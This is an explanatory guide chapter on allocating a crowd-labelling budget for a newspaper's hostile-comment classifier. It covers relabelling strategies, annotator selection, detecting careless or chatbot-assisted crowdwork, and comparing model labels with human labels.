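*Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) compared repeat labels with new items on 12 datasets, using simulated workers and decision trees trained on their labels. On a dataset of mushrooms, with workers who were right 60% of the time, buying more labels for the same 100 mushrooms worked better than labelling new ones, even though the new mushrooms themselves were free. The exchange rate probably fails here because a decision tree can add branches to fit individual wrong labels. With 50 mushrooms and workers who were right 80% of the time, labelling new mushrooms worked better, because a classifier can learn only a limited amount from 50 examples, even with perfect labels.

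When each item cost three times as much as a label and workers were right 60% of the time, labelling every item five times and taking the majority beat labelling more items once each on 11 of 12 datasets and tied on the other. Using the split of votes as training weights did at least as well as taking the majority. When workers were right 80% of the time, using the split had no advantage over the majority.

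Spreading repeats evenly is wasteful, but Sheng and colleagues found that relabeling the items whose votes are most evenly split did worse in the long run. How evenly the votes split is a poor measure of uncertainty because it ignores the number of votes. If workers are right 60% of the time, three matching votes still leave a 23% chance that the label is wrong, while 600 votes against 400 leave almost no doubt. The method therefore kept buying labels for a small set of items and never went back to items with unanimous but wrong labels.

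Their better method multiplies two kinds of uncertainty and takes the square root:

$$S=\sqrt{S_{\text{votes}}\times S_{\text{model}}}.$$

The first, $S_{\text{votes}}$, estimates the chance that the current majority is wrong, allowing for the number of votes. It is 0.31 for a two-to-one vote, 0.06 for three matching votes and practically zero for a vote of 600 to 400. The second, $S_{\text{model}}$, reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the average prediction of several models is one half. At each step, the software buys more labels for the items with the highest $S$ and recalculates.

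With workers who labeled items correctly 60% of the time, the classifier's accuracy averaged 73.7% when repeat labels were spread evenly across items. It averaged 76.4% when the software chose which items to relabel using only the existing votes, 78.8% using only the models, and 79.5% using both. Using only the models did worse than even spreading on two of the 12 datasets, while using both did better on all 12. Every item started with three labels, and the software could not buy new items.

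### Looking one label ahead

*Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling* (Chen, Lin and Zhou, 2014) treats spending the whole budget as a sequence of decisions. A perfect plan would have to account for every possible sequence of answers, which quickly becomes impossible as the number of items grows. The paper instead uses a shortcut called the optimistic knowledge gradient, which looks only one label ahead.

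In its simplest form, the method assumes that some unknown share of careful readers would call a comment hostile, and that the right label is whatever most of them would say. Let $h(a,b)$ be the probability that the current label is right after $a$ votes for "hostile" and $b$ against, if every share was equally likely at the start. The software buys the next label for the comment with the largest

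$$\max\{h(a+1,b),\,h(a,b+1)\}-h(a,b).$$

| Votes so far | Confidence now | After the more helpful answer | Optimistic gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| One each way | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| One | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| Two against one | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| Three matching | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The newspaper would therefore get one label for every comment before paying for a second label on any of them. If a comment's first two labels differed, it would pay for a third straight away.

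The word "optimistic" refers to using the better of the two possible answers. If the method averaged over both answers instead, the gain would be exactly zero unless the votes were tied, because a single vote can't overturn a majority. Averaging therefore gives the same score to a comment with one vote and a comment with three matching votes.

Chen and colleagues report better labels than existing methods at the same cost, on both synthetic and real data. They also extend the method to workers of varying reliability. But the method maximises the accuracy of the labels, whether or not they help a classifier, so it suits an archive that people will label in full. It also requests too many labels for the vegan joke. After ten votes split five to five, the joke's optimistic gain is still 0.11, compared with only 0.06 for a comment with two matching votes.

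Re-active learning, which Lin, Mausam and Weld introduced in 2016, instead chooses labels by their expected effect on the classifier. Its main method, impact sampling, looks for the label that would change the most predictions. For each comment, already labeled or not, the software retrains the classifier with each possible answer and counts how many predictions across the pool change. It weights these counts by the probability of each answer and buys the label with the highest total. If one more vote couldn't overturn a comment's current label, the software calculates how many votes could and divides their combined impact by that number.

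This is closer to what the newspaper wants, but with a million comments and two possible answers, each step would require retraining the classifier two million times. Sampling a few hundred candidates would reduce the computation. Goh and Mueller (2023), in *ActiveLab*, found that impact sampling took too much computation to run even on their image task, which had 5,000 images to choose from.

### ActiveLab's shared score

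ActiveLab puts old and new items on one scale without any imagined retraining. The score is an estimate of how likely an item's current label is to be right, and the items with the lowest scores get the next labels. For an item with at least one label, it is

$$s=\frac{w_M\,p_M+\bar{w}\,\frac{1}{K}+\sum_j w_j\,p_j}{w_M+\bar{w}+\sum_j w_j}.$$

Here $p_M$ is the classifier's probability for the current label, and $p_j$ is the probability implied by annotator $j$'s answer. The weights $w_M$ and $w_j$ reflect how far the classifier and each annotator have agreed with other evidence, $\bar{w}$ is the average annotator's weight, and $K$ is the number of categories. The $1/K$ term lowers the score most when an item has few labels. For a new item, the sum over annotators is zero, and the current label is the category the classifier rates most probable.

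If all the weights are equal and a typical annotator is right 80% of the time, the scores look like this:

| Comment | Score |
|---|---|
| New, classifier 60% sure | 0.55 |
| New, classifier 90% sure | 0.70 |
| One label, classifier 90% sure that it's right | 0.73 |
| One label, classifier 90% sure that it's wrong | 0.53 |
| Ten labels split evenly, classifier at 50% | 0.50 |

In each round, the software combines the answers so far, trains a classifier, scores every comment and buys one more label for each comment in the lowest-scoring batch. The method is most useful in cases like the second-to-last row, where it chooses to relabel a comment that is probably mislabeled before labeling a new one.

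The last row shows a weakness in Goh and Mueller's score. They designed it to give lower priority to items on which many annotators have already disagreed. This works to some extent with many categories, but with two categories an even split always scores 0.50, the lowest possible value, however many labels the comment has. So the newspaper needs a limit on labels per comment. Mauck set a limit of five in *Effectively Annotate Text Data for Transformers via Active Learning + Re-labeling*.

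### Tests with real crowd answers

A 2021 review tested seven selection methods on eight datasets of real crowd votes, including the sentence task and the anger ratings that Snow and colleagues collected in 2008. The others covered Amazon reviews, tweets about disasters and papers about exercise games. The software could request another vote for an item it had already chosen, either without limit or up to a total of three votes per item.

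Choosing the items that the classifier was least sure of worked best in most cases, but not on the most unbalanced datasets, two of which were also very noisy. On one set of disaster tweets, random selection did as well or better. A method that had learned from other datasets how to select items had beaten older methods on clean labels, but here it mostly did worse than simple uncertainty-based selection. Limiting each item to three votes gave every method a larger variety of training items, because without the limit the software could keep choosing the same few.

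The review also found that using the crowd's answers for labelled items and the classifier's predictions for the rest always beat using the classifier for everything. That helps someone sorting a fixed archive, but the newspaper needs its classifier for new comments, which nobody has labelled.

Goh and Mueller tested ActiveLab on photographs labelled by real people. They started with 1,000 labelled images and bought 500 labels a round. ActiveLab produced more accurate classifiers than random selection or the usual uncertainty scores. Mauck reports a larger gap between ActiveLab and random selection for judging whether a phrase is polite. With 275 labels, the classifier reached 91% accuracy using ActiveLab and 76% using random selection.

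All three authors worked at Cleanlab, the company that develops ActiveLab. In the comparisons, ActiveLab chose items differently and also combined answers with its own method, while the other methods used majority votes. Some of the gain may therefore come from better aggregation, which the newspaper could use without active selection.

The same problem affects the most quotable finding in the ActiveLab paper, that relabelling appears "vital" when more than 20% of labels are wrong. The experiment used simulated annotators and compared ActiveLab, which could choose old or new items, with a standard entropy score, which could choose only new ones. ActiveLab's advantage grew as the noise increased, which supports relabelling, but comparing ActiveLab with and without relabelling would have been fairer. An earlier study by Lin and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about relabelling,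 though it lacked a method that chose the repeats well.

The result for preference comparisons is more discouraging. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) trained reward models on comparisons of simulated robots' movements, with a budget of 60 questions per task. They picked questions by mutual information, the quantity behind BALD, using five ways of measuring a reward model's uncertainty. Three of the five did significantly better than random questions when the answers were synthetic, but none beat random questions on average across 12 tasks when crowdworkers answered. None predicted the crowdworkers' answers well.

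Zhou and Biyik suggest that the workers had different preferences, while each reward model represents a single set. They didn't test this, and careless answers could have the same effect. But random mistakes at a moderate rate probably don't explain the whole result, because 5% to 15% of the synthetic answers were also wrong. A trial of active selection with simulated annotators who all share one opinion is therefore weak evidence of how well it would work with a crowd.

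### How bad labels mislead the next round

A wrong label damages the classifier under both random and active selection, but under active selection it can also affect which labels the newspaper buys next. Suppose one worker marks 40 sarcastic insults as harmless in the first round. The classifier learns to classify such comments as harmless with high confidence, so they stop appearing among the uncertain ones sent for labeling, and no other worker can correct the mistake.

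Repeat labels don't expose every error. If 1,000 comments each get three independent answers from workers who are right 70% of the time, about 370 will have unanimous labels, and about 27 of those labels will be wrong. A method that looks only for disagreement will miss these errors.

Goh and Mueller warn that overconfident predictions can be especially harmful in this loop, because the classifier's output determines its future training data. Their software predicts the label of each labelled comment using a copy of the classifier that wasn't trained on that comment, since a classifier that has memorised a wrong label will reproduce it. The software also applies temperature scaling before calculating the scores, so that the classifier's confidence better matches the annotators' answers. Calibration improved several of the methods they tested.

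Neither safeguard helps if the annotators all make the same mistake, because the classifier will then be confident in the same wrong answers. The newspaper should also use about one in ten of its repeat labels on randomly chosen comments, including those the annotators agreed on, and have them labeled by workers who haven't seen them before. Editors should check some of these comments themselves.

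### Choosing who answers

Pinar Donmez and Jaime Carbonell introduced proactive learning in 2008 for annotators who can be wrong, refuse to answer or charge different prices. The software chooses an item $x$ and an annotator $k$ together. One way to write the quantity it maximises is

$$U(x,k)=P(\text{useful answer}\mid x,k)\,V(x)-C_k(x),$$

where $V(x)$ is what a right label would be worth and $C_k(x)$ is the annotator's price. Suppose an editor costs $1 and gives a useful answer 95% of the time, and a crowdworker costs 10 cents and does so 60% of the time. For a comment whose label is worth $3, the editor's net value is $1.85 and the crowdworker's is $1.70. For one worth $1, the editor's is −$0.05 and the crowdworker's is $0.50. So the editor should get the valuable comments and the crowdworker the rest.

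At each step, the software picks the best pair, pays for the answer, and updates both the classifier and the estimates. To learn which annotators will answer which comments, it can first ask about a typical comment from each cluster in the pool. A refusal lowers the estimated chance of an answer to similar comments. The software can observe refusals, but it can only estimate how often an annotator is wrong. $V(x)$ is the hardest number to supply, because nobody knows how much a label's effect on the classifier will be worth in dollars.

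Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply the same idea to comparisons of chatbot answers. They give each annotator a reliability $\beta$ for each type of question, such as law or music. If answer A's score is $d$ points higher than B's, the annotator prefers A with probability $p=\sigma(\beta d)$. An annotator with $\beta=0$ is guessing. At each step, the software asks the annotator and the question with the highest value of

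$$\beta^2\,p(1-p)\;z^{\top}H^{-1}z,$$

where $z$ and $H$ are the feature difference and information matrix from the section on comparisons. This is the D-optimal design described there, with an extra factor for the annotator. The software then updates the reward model and repeats.

Surprisingly, the most reliable annotator isn't always the most informative. The part of the formula that depends on the annotator, $\beta^2p(1-p)$, takes these values:

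| Reliability $\beta$ | Near-tie ($d=0.2$) | Clear gap ($d=1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 4.92 | 0.17 |

The best annotator is by far the most useful when two items are nearly tied. When the gap is clear, that annotator will almost certainly pick the better item, so their answer is little help in estimating how large the gap is. An annotator who sometimes picks the wrong item gives more information, because they make fewer mistakes as the gap grows.

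Liu and colleagues prove that, in the long run, choosing questions and annotators together gives estimates at least as precise as choosing only one of them. The proof treats annotators' reliabilities as known, though in practice the software has to estimate them from past answers. It also assumes that everyone judges by the same underlying scores with different amounts of noise. People without legal training may instead share a misconception, so the theorem doesn't quite support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that developers shouldn't send legal questions only to lawyers. And if the newspaper only needs to know which answer is better, it should ask the lawyer.

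The reliability model also treats unusual taste as error, so an annotator who prefers short answers in a crowd that prefers long ones will get a low $\beta$. In their 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues say a project must first decide whether to estimate an average preference, a subgroup's preference or each person's. Choosing annotators by reliability before deciding this could remove the views that a descriptive project set out to collect.

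An annotator's accuracy also changes during the day. Mortágua (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, built a recommender system that ranks available annotators by their past accuracy, mood and fatigue. Using mood and fatigue reduced labelling errors and classifier uncertainty across five datasets, including wine quality and handwritten digits, but the gains in classifier accuracy were smaller.

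The annotators were simulated, and Mortágua programmed mood and fatigue to affect their work, so it isn't surprising that a system with access to both made better choices. The thesis shows how much this information could help if the assumed effects are right. A newspaper can't observe a crowdworker's mood, and asking about it would be intrusive. It could compare accuracy on gold items early and late in a session, and limit the length of sessions if accuracy falls.

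All these methods require the chosen person to be available. On an open platform, where workers pick their own tasks, the newspaper usually can't send a particular comment to a particular worker. Goh and Mueller left the choice of annotator out of ActiveLab because they considered such control too rigid for many projects. A practical compromise is to have crowdworkers give the first answers and editors or proven workers settle the doubtful ones.

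### Revising the split after a pilot

The newspaper can't know in advance how much mistakes in the labels will hurt its classifier, so it should spend the $300 in five rounds of $60. The thresholds are judgement calls.

1. Use the first $60 for a pilot in which three different workers label each of 200 comments. Take half of the comments from those that readers reported, so that there are enough hostile ones. Have editors label 50, to estimate the workers' accuracy in each category.
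2. If workers are right less than about 65% of the time in either category, stop and fix the guideline or the recruitment. Buying more of the same labels would be a poor use of the money.
3. Otherwise, compare two training sets that cost the same: 195 pilot comments with one label each, and 65 with the majority of three. Repeat this with many random draws, and measure accuracy on a separate test set with trusted labels.
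4. If the larger set wins clearly, spend 80% of the next round on new comments and 20% on repeats. If the smaller set wins clearly, spend 60% on repeats. If the results are close, choose the 80/20 split, because a small pilot can't show how much variety the classifier is still missing.
5. Apart from the random checks, buy repeats where the classifier contradicts the label or where a single worker has marked a comment as hostile. Allow no more than five labels per comment.
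6. After each round, retrain the classifier twice, once without that round's repeat labels and once without an equal number of its new comments. If removing the repeats does more harm, move 20 percentage points of the next round's budget to repeats. If removing the new comments does more harm, move 20 points the other way.

Each comparison in step 6 needs several training runs, and the newspaper should change the split only if the difference is larger than the variation between runs. If removing either group makes no measurable difference for two rounds, the newspaper should stop buying training labels and spend the rest of the budget on a better test set.

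## Catching careless, fraudulent and machine-written answers

Before the newspaper acts on a suspicious batch of labels, it has to work out what probably went wrong. A worker who misread the guideline needs an explanation, while a person who runs five accounts shouldn't get five votes. The budget formulas don't distinguish between these causes of wrong labels.

| Cause | Typical pattern | Response |
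|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Mistakes on one kind of comment, such as quoted insults | Explain the rule, pay, and relabel those comments |
| Fatigue | Accuracy falls late in a session | Pay, shorten sessions, and relabel the late comments |
| Careless clicking | Mistakes on easy comments throughout, or the same answer every time | Warn the worker, stop sending tasks, and discard the labels |
| Shared or false accounts | Several accounts make the same unusual mistakes | Ask the platform to check identities, and count the accounts as one person |
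| Undisclosed use of a language model | Pasted text, or labels that closely follow a model's | Ask the worker what they used, and keep the labels apart from the rest |

Careless, fraudulent and machine-written answers are easy to confuse. In 2022, two researchers reported that fewer than 3% of the questionnaire responses in their sample came from people, and blamed bots for the rest. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that later papers attributed most of the poor answers to people.

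### What each signal catches

| Signal | What it detects | How people evade it | Whom it wrongly accuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden gold items | Carelessness, misread rules, fatigue | They recognise repeated items or share the answers | Unlucky workers, and anyone who corrects a wrong gold answer |
| Attention checks | People who aren't reading | They let a chatbot answer | Careful people who miss one line |
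| Completion time | Very fast clicking | They leave the page open before submitting | Experienced workers |
| Repeated items | Random clicking | They always give the same answer | People who have learned the rule or changed their mind |
| Unusual agreement between accounts | Copying, shared accounts, use of the same model | They add a few random answers | Housemates, and people who misread a rule in the same way |
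| Text style | Text copied from a chatbot | They ask for plainer writing or retype it | Formal writers, and people who use translation or grammar software |

Gold items are the most useful of these for the newspaper's comments. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of gold items should equal the square root of the number of labels a worker supplies, so someone who labels 400 comments would get 20. It also warns that workers notice and flag gold items when a small set is reused. For comparisons of chatbot answers, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) recommends using pairs where the better answer is almost certain. Gold items may not work for open-ended writing, which often needs a manual check afterwards, as *On the state of reporting in crowdsourcing experiments* (2021)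 points out.

Frequent checks also give good workers more chances to fail. If the newspaper repeated its ten-item entry test five times during the job and dismissed anyone who scored below eight even once, it would lose about 30% of workers who are right 90% of the time. Judging workers by a running total of their scores would be fairer.

Repeating items to check workers' consistency needs similar care. Someone who picks at random between two answers will contradict themselves half the time, but a good worker will sometimes do so too, and someone who marks everything "not hostile" will always be consistent.

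When two accounts agree, their shared mistakes are more informative than their shared correct answers. Two workers who answer independently and are each wrong on 10% of comments should both be wrong on about four out of 400. Thirty shared mistakes would be suspicious, unless most were on sarcastic comments that both workers had misread.

### Signals in a real survey

*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) tested several signals of model use in a survey about drones, with 250 participants from Prolific and Mechanical Turk. The software logged copying, pasting and switching between browser tabs. Xu and Malkin suspected a participant of using a model if that person copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted text as many times as there were open-ended questions, or said they had used one. Nobody knew for certain who had used a model, so the results compare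 suspected users with everyone else.

Participants suspected of using a chatbot took a median of about ten minutes, against six for the others, although the difference could be due to chance. Only 67% of them answered a simple comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the others. Chatbots answer that question easily, so some of these people were probably using one for the written answers and clicking carelessly through the rest. Rejecting everyone who failed the question would also have rejected 9% of the participants not under suspicion.

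Some odd questions produced clearer differences. When the survey asked whom people would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected users named a scientist or technologist, compared with one of the other 153 participants. Such an answer is a useful clue about a group, but it doesn't justify refusing to pay an individual.

Two people also read the answers and judged who had used a model. They missed 11 participants whom the software had flagged and suspected six whom it hadn't. Copying or pasting alone is even weaker evidence, since 31% of participants did so at least once. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that 45% did so in one Prolific study, and notes that some people use models innocently, for instance to translate instructions.

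Even with pasting blocked, at least 27.5% of Mechanical Turk participants appeared to use a language model, and 29.4% gave irrelevant answers or replied only "yes" or "no" to open-ended questions. Shared networks were another warning sign. In the ordinary version of the survey, 41% of Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific.

### What researchers have noticed

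Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 100 had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, and 44 of the 100 said they had seen model-written ones. The 44 could give several answers to each question:

| Question | Answers, with the number of researchers |
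|---|---|
| What made them suspicious? | AI-like style (28), unusually fast work (28), overly fluent or generic text (19), similar answers from several workers (14), formatting marks (14), resemblance to known model output (13), workers who said so (9), detection software (5) |
| What precautions had they taken? | Warnings (21), attention checks (19), blocking copy and paste (10), CAPTCHA tests (6) |
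| What did they do with the answers? | Excluded them (25), kept them with a label (12), set them aside for separate analysis (11), kept them as normal (6) |
| What did they do about the workers? | Rejected the work (17), blocked the worker (17), withheld payment (7), reported the worker (7), confronted the worker (7), nothing (13) |

Forty-one of the 44 had expected workers to use models. Ten of them took no precautions, and five of those ten said they didn't know what to do.

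The 44% is the share of responding researchers who reported seeing model-written answers, not the rate at which crowdworkers use models. A researcher who noticed one such answer in ten years counts the same as one who noticed hundreds, and people who worry about the problem were more likely to respond. Some of the suspected answers may have been written by humans, and other researchers may have missed real cases. Among researchers with more than five years of crowdsourcing experience, 60% reported seeing model-written answers, perhaps because they had run more studies.

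Their reliance on speed fits poorly with Xu and Malkin's timings. Very fast work is a good reason to suspect carelessness but weak evidence that someone used a chatbot.

### How often workers use models

In the best-known early study, from 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers had used a model to summarise text. Chatbots are particularly good at summarising, so this is not a good estimate for crowdwork as a whole. In a later experiment by Veselovsky and others, up to 24% of workers used a model even after the researchers asked them not to.

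In a summer 2025 survey with the same entry requirements on both platforms, Xu and Malkin suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk. Each platform had only about 50 participants, so the Prolific figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%. Some of the Mechanical Turk participants may have said they used a model only because they were clicking at random.

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (October 2026) made the largest direct measurement of AI-assisted answers in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the Prolific records of 408 people with their ChatGPT histories. The records covered 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had supplied or materially added to an answer in 1.00% of them, and this share didn't detectably rise over the period.

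Most workers (68%) had submitted at least one assisted answer, but 5% of workers accounted for 64% of all assisted submissions. Without those 21 workers, the rate of assisted submissions would have been 0.40%. Finding the few frequent users would therefore remove most assisted submissions, and a worker's record across many tasks is better evidence of frequent use than one odd answer.

The 1% figure could be too low, because 76.5% of the participants also used other chatbots that the researchers couldn't see. It could be too high for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly. It's also an average across more than 127,000 studies, so rates could still be high in some tasks, such as summarising.

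Browser agents, language models that read and operate a web page without a person, are a separate problem. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026) tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It detected automation in 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and in 1% or less on every other platform. The automated responses it detected looked more like the work of old scripted bots than of language models. Differences between human respondents on different kinds of platform affected data quality much more than automation did. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific paid for the study and employs two of its authors, and that outsiders can't test the detection software.

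*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026) found failure rates of 6% to 41% on its tests across seven platforms, compared with only 2.4% among people who took the tests in person. But people probably pay more attention in person than at home, so some of the online failures may come from careless humans rather than AI agents.

Low rates may not last. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) had nine agents complete a survey 40 times each. Three ran on an ordinary graphics card and cost only electricity. Every agent failed at least one check, but no single check caught all nine. Paste logging caught two agents every time and never caught the others. One hidden instruction always caught the five agents built on free browser software, but never the four commercial ones.

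Video may be a better test for now. In a study by Celebi and colleagues, cited in *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), 98% of Prolific respondents passed a video attention check, compared with 17% of AI agents.

### When only a click remains

Rilla and colleagues found that written answers distinguished agents from people better than timing or ratings did. But the newspaper's comment labels are clicks, which have no writing style to inspect. About half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found included a choice, a rating or another short fixed answer.

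Prolific introduced a check for model-written text in May 2025, but it covers only free-text questions. Phelim Bradley, the company's chief executive, wrote in an open letter that a newer check looks for non-human behaviour on every question and was 100% accurate in internal tests. That check targets agents, though, and may miss a person who reads a chatbot's answer and clicks it themselves.

One approach is to measure what a worker's labels add to a model's. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, first have a language model label the items, then compare workers within each group of items to which the model gave the same label. For a yes-or-no question, a worker's score is roughly

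$$P(\text{agree with a peer on the same item})-P(\text{agree with a peer on different items}).$$

Suppose the model marks a group of comments as hostile and is right about 70% of them. Two workers who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of these comments. When the software compares one worker's answer on one comment with the other's answer on a different comment, they match 55% of the time. A careful worker's score is the difference between these two rates, 0.27. A worker who copies the model always answers "hostile", which matches a careful peer's answer 66% of the time whether the comments are the same or different, so the copier scores zero.

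A random clicker also scores zero, so you can't tell from the score which of the two happened. The method also needs enough honest peers, and works less well if workers use a different model from the one the newspaper used. Zhang and colleagues tested it by adding simulated cheaters to two real datasets of subjective labels. On mixed crowds, it was the most robust of the methods they compared, but they concluded that it may not catch people who combine their own judgement with a model's in more complicated ways. A careful worker with unusual opinions can also get a low score, which makes the method risky for a descriptive survey.

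### Readers who choose between two answers

Suppose the newspaper's chatbot sometimes shows a reader two answers and asks which is better. Readers know what they wanted to ask, but nobody pays them to choose carefully, and the newspaper can't slip gold questions into their conversations. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, get round this by having a stronger and a weaker model write the two answers. If attentive users prefer the stronger model's answer with average probability $\mu$, then a user with attentiveness $\eta$ chooses it with probability

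$$\frac12+\eta\left(\mu-\frac12\right).$$

An attentiveness of 0 means choosing by coin flip, and 1 means choosing as a fully attentive user would. The software uses expectation-maximisation, the method behind Dawid and Skene's two steps, to estimate how attentiveness varies across users. It then estimates each user's attentiveness and keeps the choices of users whose attentiveness is above a cutoff.

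For example, suppose $\mu$ is 0.98, 80% of users have an attentiveness of 0.98, and the rest are casual users with an attentiveness of 0.2. The attentive users pick the stronger model's answer 97% of the time, and the casual ones 60% of the time. A user who picks it ten times out of ten is almost certainly attentive, but one who picks it only eight times has a 51% chance of being attentive.

The method requires a value for $\mu$, which can't be estimated from the choices alone. A fully attentive user with $\mu=0.6$ and a mostly careless one with $\mu=1$ and $\eta=0.2$ both pick the stronger model 60% of the time. Cai and Li suggest having experts judge a few dozen pairs to estimate $\mu$.

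They tested the method on 400 simulated users who made 50 choices each, keeping the 80% who seemed most attentive:

| How often attentive users prefer the stronger model | Win rate, trained on all choices | Win rate after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 58% | 64% |
| 74% | 60% | 64% |
| 50% (both answers from the same model) | 59% | 59% |

The win rate is how often the trained chatbot beat its original version. The filter helped only when the two models differed in quality.

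The simulated users behaved exactly as the formula assumes, and one reward model supplied all the careful choices. Real readers have different tastes and ask different questions. A reader who likes the weaker model's shorter answers, or who asks easy questions that both models answer well, will look careless. Nobody loses pay, but the filter could remove the preferences of a whole group of readers. The newspaper should check whether it more often removes people who ask about certain subjects or write in certain languages.

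### Why a flag shouldn't trigger rejection

Even a good check flags mostly honest work when the behaviour it looks for is rare. Suppose a model helped with 1% of 10,000 submissions, and a check catches 90% of those but also flags 2.4% of the rest. It will flag 90 assisted submissions and about 238 honest ones, so 73% of the flags will be false. If a model helped with 84% of submissions, fewer than 1% of the flags would be false.

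A second warning sign helps only if its innocent explanation differs from the first one's. For example, an honest worker who drafts answers in a word processor will set off both the paste check and the tab-switching check.

Rejection can also harm a worker far beyond the lost fee. A worker with 5,000 approved tasks and no rejections falls below a 98% approval rate after 103 rejections. If each comment counts as a task, one disputed batch could disqualify them from every project that requires 98%.

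The strongest argument against paying everyone is that it gives people no reason to follow the rules. Among submissions with a payment decision, Sehgal and colleagues found 60 that were AI-assisted even though the instructions clearly prohibited AI, and the buyers paid for all 60. Xu and Malkin say that platforms should make misconduct easier to report, with safeguards against abuse. But the newspaper can deter cheating without refusing to pay on weak evidence. *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026) recommends recruiting widely for a first study and inviting back only people who gave good answers. The prospect of more work then gives people a reason to take care.

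When the newspaper finds a suspicious batch, it could proceed like this:

1. Before work starts, tell workers whether they may use chatbots, translation or grammar software, what the website records, and how to appeal. Ask afterwards what they used, and promise that the answer won't affect their pay.
2. When software flags a batch, keep its labels out of training and stop sending that worker new tasks. Don't reject anything yet.
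3. Have an editor review the worker's whole record, including accuracy on gold items, and look for each of the five causes. The editor should also check that the gold answers are right.
4. Show the worker the evidence, without revealing reusable gold answers, and give them a week to reply. If the platform would pay automatically before then, let it.
5. Decide separately whether to use the labels, pay for them and offer more work. If the cause is still uncertain, pay in full and buy replacement labels. At ten cents a label, paying for 200 doubtful ones costs $20.
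6. Refuse payment only for strong evidence of deliberate rule-breaking, such as one person running several accounts, and only if the platform's rules allow it. Someone who didn't make the first decision should hear any appeal, and the newspaper should reverse the rejection if the appeal succeeds.
7. Record how many labels it excluded and why, then train the classifier with and without them. If the results differ, the newspaper should report both.

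## Deciding which labels a language model can supply

When a worker pastes in a chatbot's answers, the newspaper pays ten cents for a label it could get from a language model for about a tenth of a cent. The newspaper could instead use a model openly as an annotator, with a prompt it has written and tested.

The idea of using language models to label text spread in 2023, when Gilardi and colleagues found that ChatGPT matched trained annotators' labels more often than crowdworkers did on several text tasks, at about a thirtieth of the cost. Models have changed a lot since then, and the newspaper also needs to know how well a classifier trained on a model's labels works.

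### Human and model labels on the same comments

Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, trained classifiers to find hostility towards immigrants in TikTok comments. They started with 277,902 German comments from the accounts of six political parties. A language model picked out the 25,974 that concerned immigration, and six crowdworkers labelled 5,000 of those. Each of the 3,800 training comments has a label from one worker, and each of the 1,200 evaluation comments has labels from three or six.

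Annotators judged whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. A comment counted as hostile only if both answers were yes. Two models, GPT-5.2 and the open-weight Qwen3.5, labeled all 25,974 comments using the same two questions.

Hakimi and colleagues trained four classifiers ten times in each of seven conditions. In six, either people or a model labelled 530 actively chosen comments, 530 random ones or all 3,800. In the seventh, a model labelled about 25,000. The researchers tried four acquisition functions in the active conditions. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two categories. F1 combines the share of flagged comments that are correctly flagged with the share of true cases found.

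| Training labels | german-bert | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | xlm-r-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, 3,800 | 0.740 | 0.726 | 0.735 | 0.725 |
| GPT-5.2, 3,800 | 0.736 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.724 |
| GPT-5.2, about 25,000 | 0.718 | 0.771 | 0.759 | 0.752 |
| Qwen3.5, about 25,000 | 0.739 | 0.748 | 0.724 | 0.730 |
| GPT-5.2 with one question, 3,800 | 0.705 | 0.710 | 0.706 | 0.703 |
| GPT-5.2 with one question, about 25,000 | 0.739 | 0.751 | 0.749 | 0.742 |
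| People, 530 chosen by entropy | 0.714 | 0.703 | 0.706 | 0.704 |
| People, 530 at random | 0.695 | 0.677 | 0.690 | 0.702 |

With equal numbers of labels, GPT-5.2's labels worked about as well as human labels for training three classifiers and better for the fourth. About 25,000 GPT-5.2 labels worked better than the 3,800 human labels for three of the four classifiers.

The 25,000 model labels cost $28, and Hakimi and colleagues estimate that the 3,800 human labels cost $316. That estimate is too high because it spreads the study's cost evenly over 5,000 comments, even though 1,200 of them got several labels each. Splitting the cost by number of labels instead gives about $194 for the training set. The other $222 paid for the evaluation set, which the newspaper would need even if a model labelled the training data.

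No active learning method reliably beat random selection. Entropy sampling came closest, with the best learning curve in 11 of 12 combinations of classifier and annotator, but its lead was only about 0.01. The model had already filtered the pool, so active selection had fewer irrelevant comments to avoid.

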